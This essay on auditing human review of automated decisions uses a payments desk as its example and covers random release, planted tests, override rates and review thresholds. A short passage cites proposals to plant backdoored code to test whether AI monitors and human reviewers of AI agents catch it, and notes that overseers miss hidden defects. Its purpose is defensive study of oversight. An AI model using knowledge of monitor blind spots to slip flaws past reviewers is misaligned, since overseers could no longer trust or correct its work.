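Auditing payments works because the truth about a payment is usually available somewhere, but an organisation may never learn whether it was right to refuse a case. A lender, for example, can't easily count the rejected applicants who would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court sees whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released them. The "labels" are the known outcomes, and they are selective because past decisions determine which cases have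 one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive well beyond criminal justice.

Automatically blocking cases also removes data needed to retrain the model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat described a model that worked well until his team retrained it a year later by the same method and the new version did much worse. He attributed most of the drop to missing data rather than to fraudsters changing their behaviour. The first model had blocked the payments it scored as risky, so the new training data didn't include the outcomes of those payments.

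His remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments that would be blocked and see how many are fraudulent. In his illustration, a company handles a million payments, and 100,000 of them score above 50, the cut-off for blocking. It lets through 5% of these, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so about 80,000 of the 100,000, or 80%, were fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the cut-off, so the model identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

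In a better version, the company releases more payments near the cut-off, where it is least certain, and almost none with very high scores. It then weights each released payment by the inverse of its chance of release, so one released with probability 0.2 counts as five. The company can use the same records to estimate what would happen if it raised its cut-off to 70. But a fraud released with probability 0.001 counts as a thousand, so one unexpected result among the highest scores can distort the estimate.

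Deliberately letting fraud through costs money, so Manapat suggests agreeing a budget for it, such as $10,000 a month. If each fraud costs $50, that covers 200 frauds, or about 250 random releases on his illustrative figures. That many releases is enough to estimate the share of correct blocks to within about five percentage points.

The payments desk shouldn't release £4,000 to a suspected forger just to learn whether the request was genuine, because it can phone the supplier instead. Random release makes sense when no investigation could reveal the outcome, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Even then, the lender should keep the test loans small, since some borrowers will be left with debts they can't repay. It should not refuse good applicants at random as a test.

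### Planting errors for reviewers

To measure the catch rate, d, the desk has to know how many errors its clerks saw, and the surest way to know is to plant errors in their work. Airports have long done this with X-ray machines that add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener reports it. A screener who reports the item learns immediately that it was a test.

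*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also caught more of the real items. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's image score.

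But it takes many planted images to measure one person. Buser and colleagues calculated how reliable the scores were, meaning how much of the variation between screeners reflected real differences rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. A clerk who reviews 200 payments a month, 2.9% of them planted as tests, would see about six tests a month and need almost a year and a half to reach 100, so a small desk should pool its clerks' results instead of ranking them.

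Planted tests can also become too easy. In the last half-year of the study, a screener's score needed 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, up from 93 in the first half-year, probably because many screeners were catching nearly everything. They may have become better at the job or just familiar with the images. They caught 79% of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the planted images, some of which may have looked artificial. A desk whose clerks catch 90% of planted forgeries should therefore expect them to catch a smaller share of real ones. It could base new tests on recent near misses and retire planted forgeries that every clerk catches.

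Buser and colleagues warn against dropping covert tests, partly because screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no planted image. A payments desk can run a similar test by having a colleague email a fake invoice from outside the company, with a later block to prevent any money from leaving. This tests the system as well as the clerks. If the system pays half of the fake invoices without escalating them, and clerks stop 80% of the rest, the desk stops only 40% overall.

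*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for companies that develop advanced AI, where AI monitors already do most of the reviewing of AI agents' work. The companies would plant flaws, such as code with a hidden way in for an attacker, and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. According to the paper, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who work downstream of those monitors.

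Asking reviewers how well they are doing is no substitute for testing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Because they ran generic checks, they were confident while missing hidden defects. Reviewers who do well on one kind of review may also not do well on another. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), there is little research on whether developers who check an agent's code closely are equally careful about the commands it proposes. A desk that approves both new accounts and invoices should test each kind of approval separately.

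### Recording what review changes

For each review, the desk should record what the system proposed, what the clerk decided and why, and how the payment turned out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI companies automate their own research, suggests also recording how much AI helped the reviewer, how severe each defect was and when it came to light. The timing is especially useful because if the desk finds as many errors as before but more of them after payment, its reviews have probably got worse.

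*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. A lack of overrides is a good warning sign once there are enough cases. At an error rate of 1%, a perfect clerk has a 37% chance of finding nothing to override in 100 payments, and a 5% chance in 300. The paper also compares the time reviewers take with the time available. If a competent clerk can't finish before the deadline, it recommends moving the action out of the approval queue and letting the system act within set limits. For a payment that can't be recalled, extending the deadline would be safer.

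Managers shouldn't reward clerks for the number of overrides they make, because clerks could raise it by rejecting good payments. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides, reports of near misses and whether reviewers could actually change the outcome. It uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for control that exists mainly in appearance. The desk can test whether clerks can change the outcome by having one reject a dummy payment and checking that the system doesn't send it anyway.

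### Retesting after a model change

A new model can be as accurate as the old one and still need a different amount of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. On 1,000 payments a month, the difference is 96 checks, or £384. The second system's confidence scores were probably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which an accuracy figure doesn't show. Models also differ widely in how readily they escalate.

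The desk should keep a few thousand past payments with known outcomes and test every new model on them before it handles real money. The desk can then run the new model beside the old one for a week or two, without letting it make payments, and have clerks check every payment on which the two disagree. Clerks should also check a sample of the payments on which the models agree, because both may make the same mistake. They also need new planted tests based on the new model's errors, which may differ from the ones they have learned to spot.

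McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) says that agents in use often need adjusting every couple of days as models, connected systems and business requirements change. Few desks could repeat the whole procedure that often. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the saved payments automatically after any change and keep the full trial for a new model or a new type of payment. The desk also has to keep adding recent cases to the saved set so that the tests include current forgeries.

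### Widening and withdrawing automation

Organisations should decide in advance which results would change the desk's coverage, because after a bad month, people who depend on the system will be tempted to explain the errors away. Claude Code already has a simple rule of this kind, which returns it to manual approval after a set number of blocked actions.

For payments that can't be recalled, the desk might suspend automation whenever an audit of 300 finds at least two errors. If the true error rate is 0.1%, this will happen by chance in about 4% of audits. If the rate has risen to 1%, it will happen in about 80% of them. Over a year of monthly audits, even a system with a 0.1% error rate has a 36% chance of at least one suspension. A suspension should therefore start an investigation, not permanently end the automation.

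Widening automation should take longer than narrowing it, because an unnecessary check costs £4 and a wrong payment costs £4,000. The desk might automate one more type of payment after 3,000 verified cases without an error. If the vendor replaces the model every two months, a desk with 1,000 payments a month will never collect 3,000 cases from one version. It can make up some of the shortfall by running the new model on saved payments, but those can't show how it handles new kinds of fraud. If the model changes that often, a person should probably keep approving the payments.

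### Pressure to cut the cost of review

For the banking customer-service agent that McKinsey analysed, human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable running costs and tokens only 20–25%. McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of runs when an agent helps sign up new banking customers. These estimates come from McKinsey's own work with companies. The cost shares leave out fixed costs such as infrastructure, and the article doesn't estimate the losses that oversight prevents.

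A manager who needs to save money will look at review first. If oversight is 70% of the variable cost, halving it saves 35%, whereas halving a token bill that makes up 25% saves only 12.5%. McKinsey advises companies to redesign their workflows so that fewer cases need human attention and reviews are simpler. This is good advice if the redesign makes the system more accurate or gives reviewers clearer evidence. But a desk can also reduce escalations by lowering its threshold, and managers can't tell the difference from a cost report.

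Suppose the desk stops checking 100 unrecallable payments a month and saves £400. One in 200 of these payments is wrong, and the clerks used to stop half of the errors. The change adds an expected loss of £1,000 a month, but the loss comes as a single £4,000 payment about once every four months. In nearly four months out of five, no extra loss occurs and the change appears only to save money. Any report on the cost of review should therefore also show the current estimate of expected losses.

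### Who owns the threshold

One named person should own each threshold and answer for both the cost of review and the losses. At the payments desk this might be the head of finance operations. The vendor bears neither, and a team judged on speed will care mainly about delays. Someone outside the desk should run the audits and planted tests, so that the owner isn't checking their own decisions.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example of how to divide these powers, using a system that evaluates job applicants from transcribed speech. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the applicant independently. A second overseer monitors the whole system and can stop the evaluation module. A compliance overseer can also stop the module, and suggests solutions to fairness problems. The main risk in the example is that the transcription makes more errors for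 certain applicants, a pattern that someone handling one application at a time could easily miss.

On the payments desk, a clerk could stop any payment, and either the owner or the auditor could stop the whole system. Lowering the threshold should require the owner's decision and a record of the evidence for it. McKinsey recommends covering the economics of agents in quarterly business reviews. Those reviews would also be a convenient time to go through thresholds, exemptions and audit results together.

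### Steps that catch nothing

Eventually, some review step will go months without catching an error. Errors may have become rare, or reviewers may have stopped looking. To find out which, the organisation can plant errors for reviewers to catch and audit a random sample of decisions. If reviewers catch the planted errors and the audit finds hardly any real ones, the step has little left to catch. If reviewers miss the planted errors, the organisation should repair or replace the step.

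When a check catches nothing, the cost of the errors it is meant to stop determines how long to wait before concluding that it isn't worth keeping. A £4 check pays for itself if it stops one £40 error in every ten checks, or one £4,000 error in every thousand. By the rule of three, 30 checks without a catch are good evidence that the check stops fewer than one error in every ten payments, but equally good evidence that it stops fewer than one in every thousand takes about 3,000 checks. A desk that makes 200 unrecallable payments a month would have only 2,400 checks after a year.

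A deterrent can be useful without catching anybody. If one clerk adds a bank account and another releases the money, there may be no thefts to detect because nobody tries to steal. Removing the second clerk might make no visible difference until someone notices the opportunity. The desk can replace some deterrents with random checks, which cost less and still put a thief at risk of being caught. It should keep the separation of duties for every new account, because a dishonest clerk who could see that a payment didn't need a second clerk would need only one such payment to steal money.

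Wei You Pan, writing in The Business Times, accepts that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. If its only purpose is to keep a record, an automatic log usually works better than a click, which shows that a clerk pressed a button but not what they examined. Where the law requires a person to take part in the decision, the step has to stay, and the reviewer needs enough time to do it properly. If nobody can identify an error, a deterrent effect or a duty that justifies the step, the owner should remove it. They should start with a random half of the low-value payments and compare audits of the two halves before removing it from the rest.
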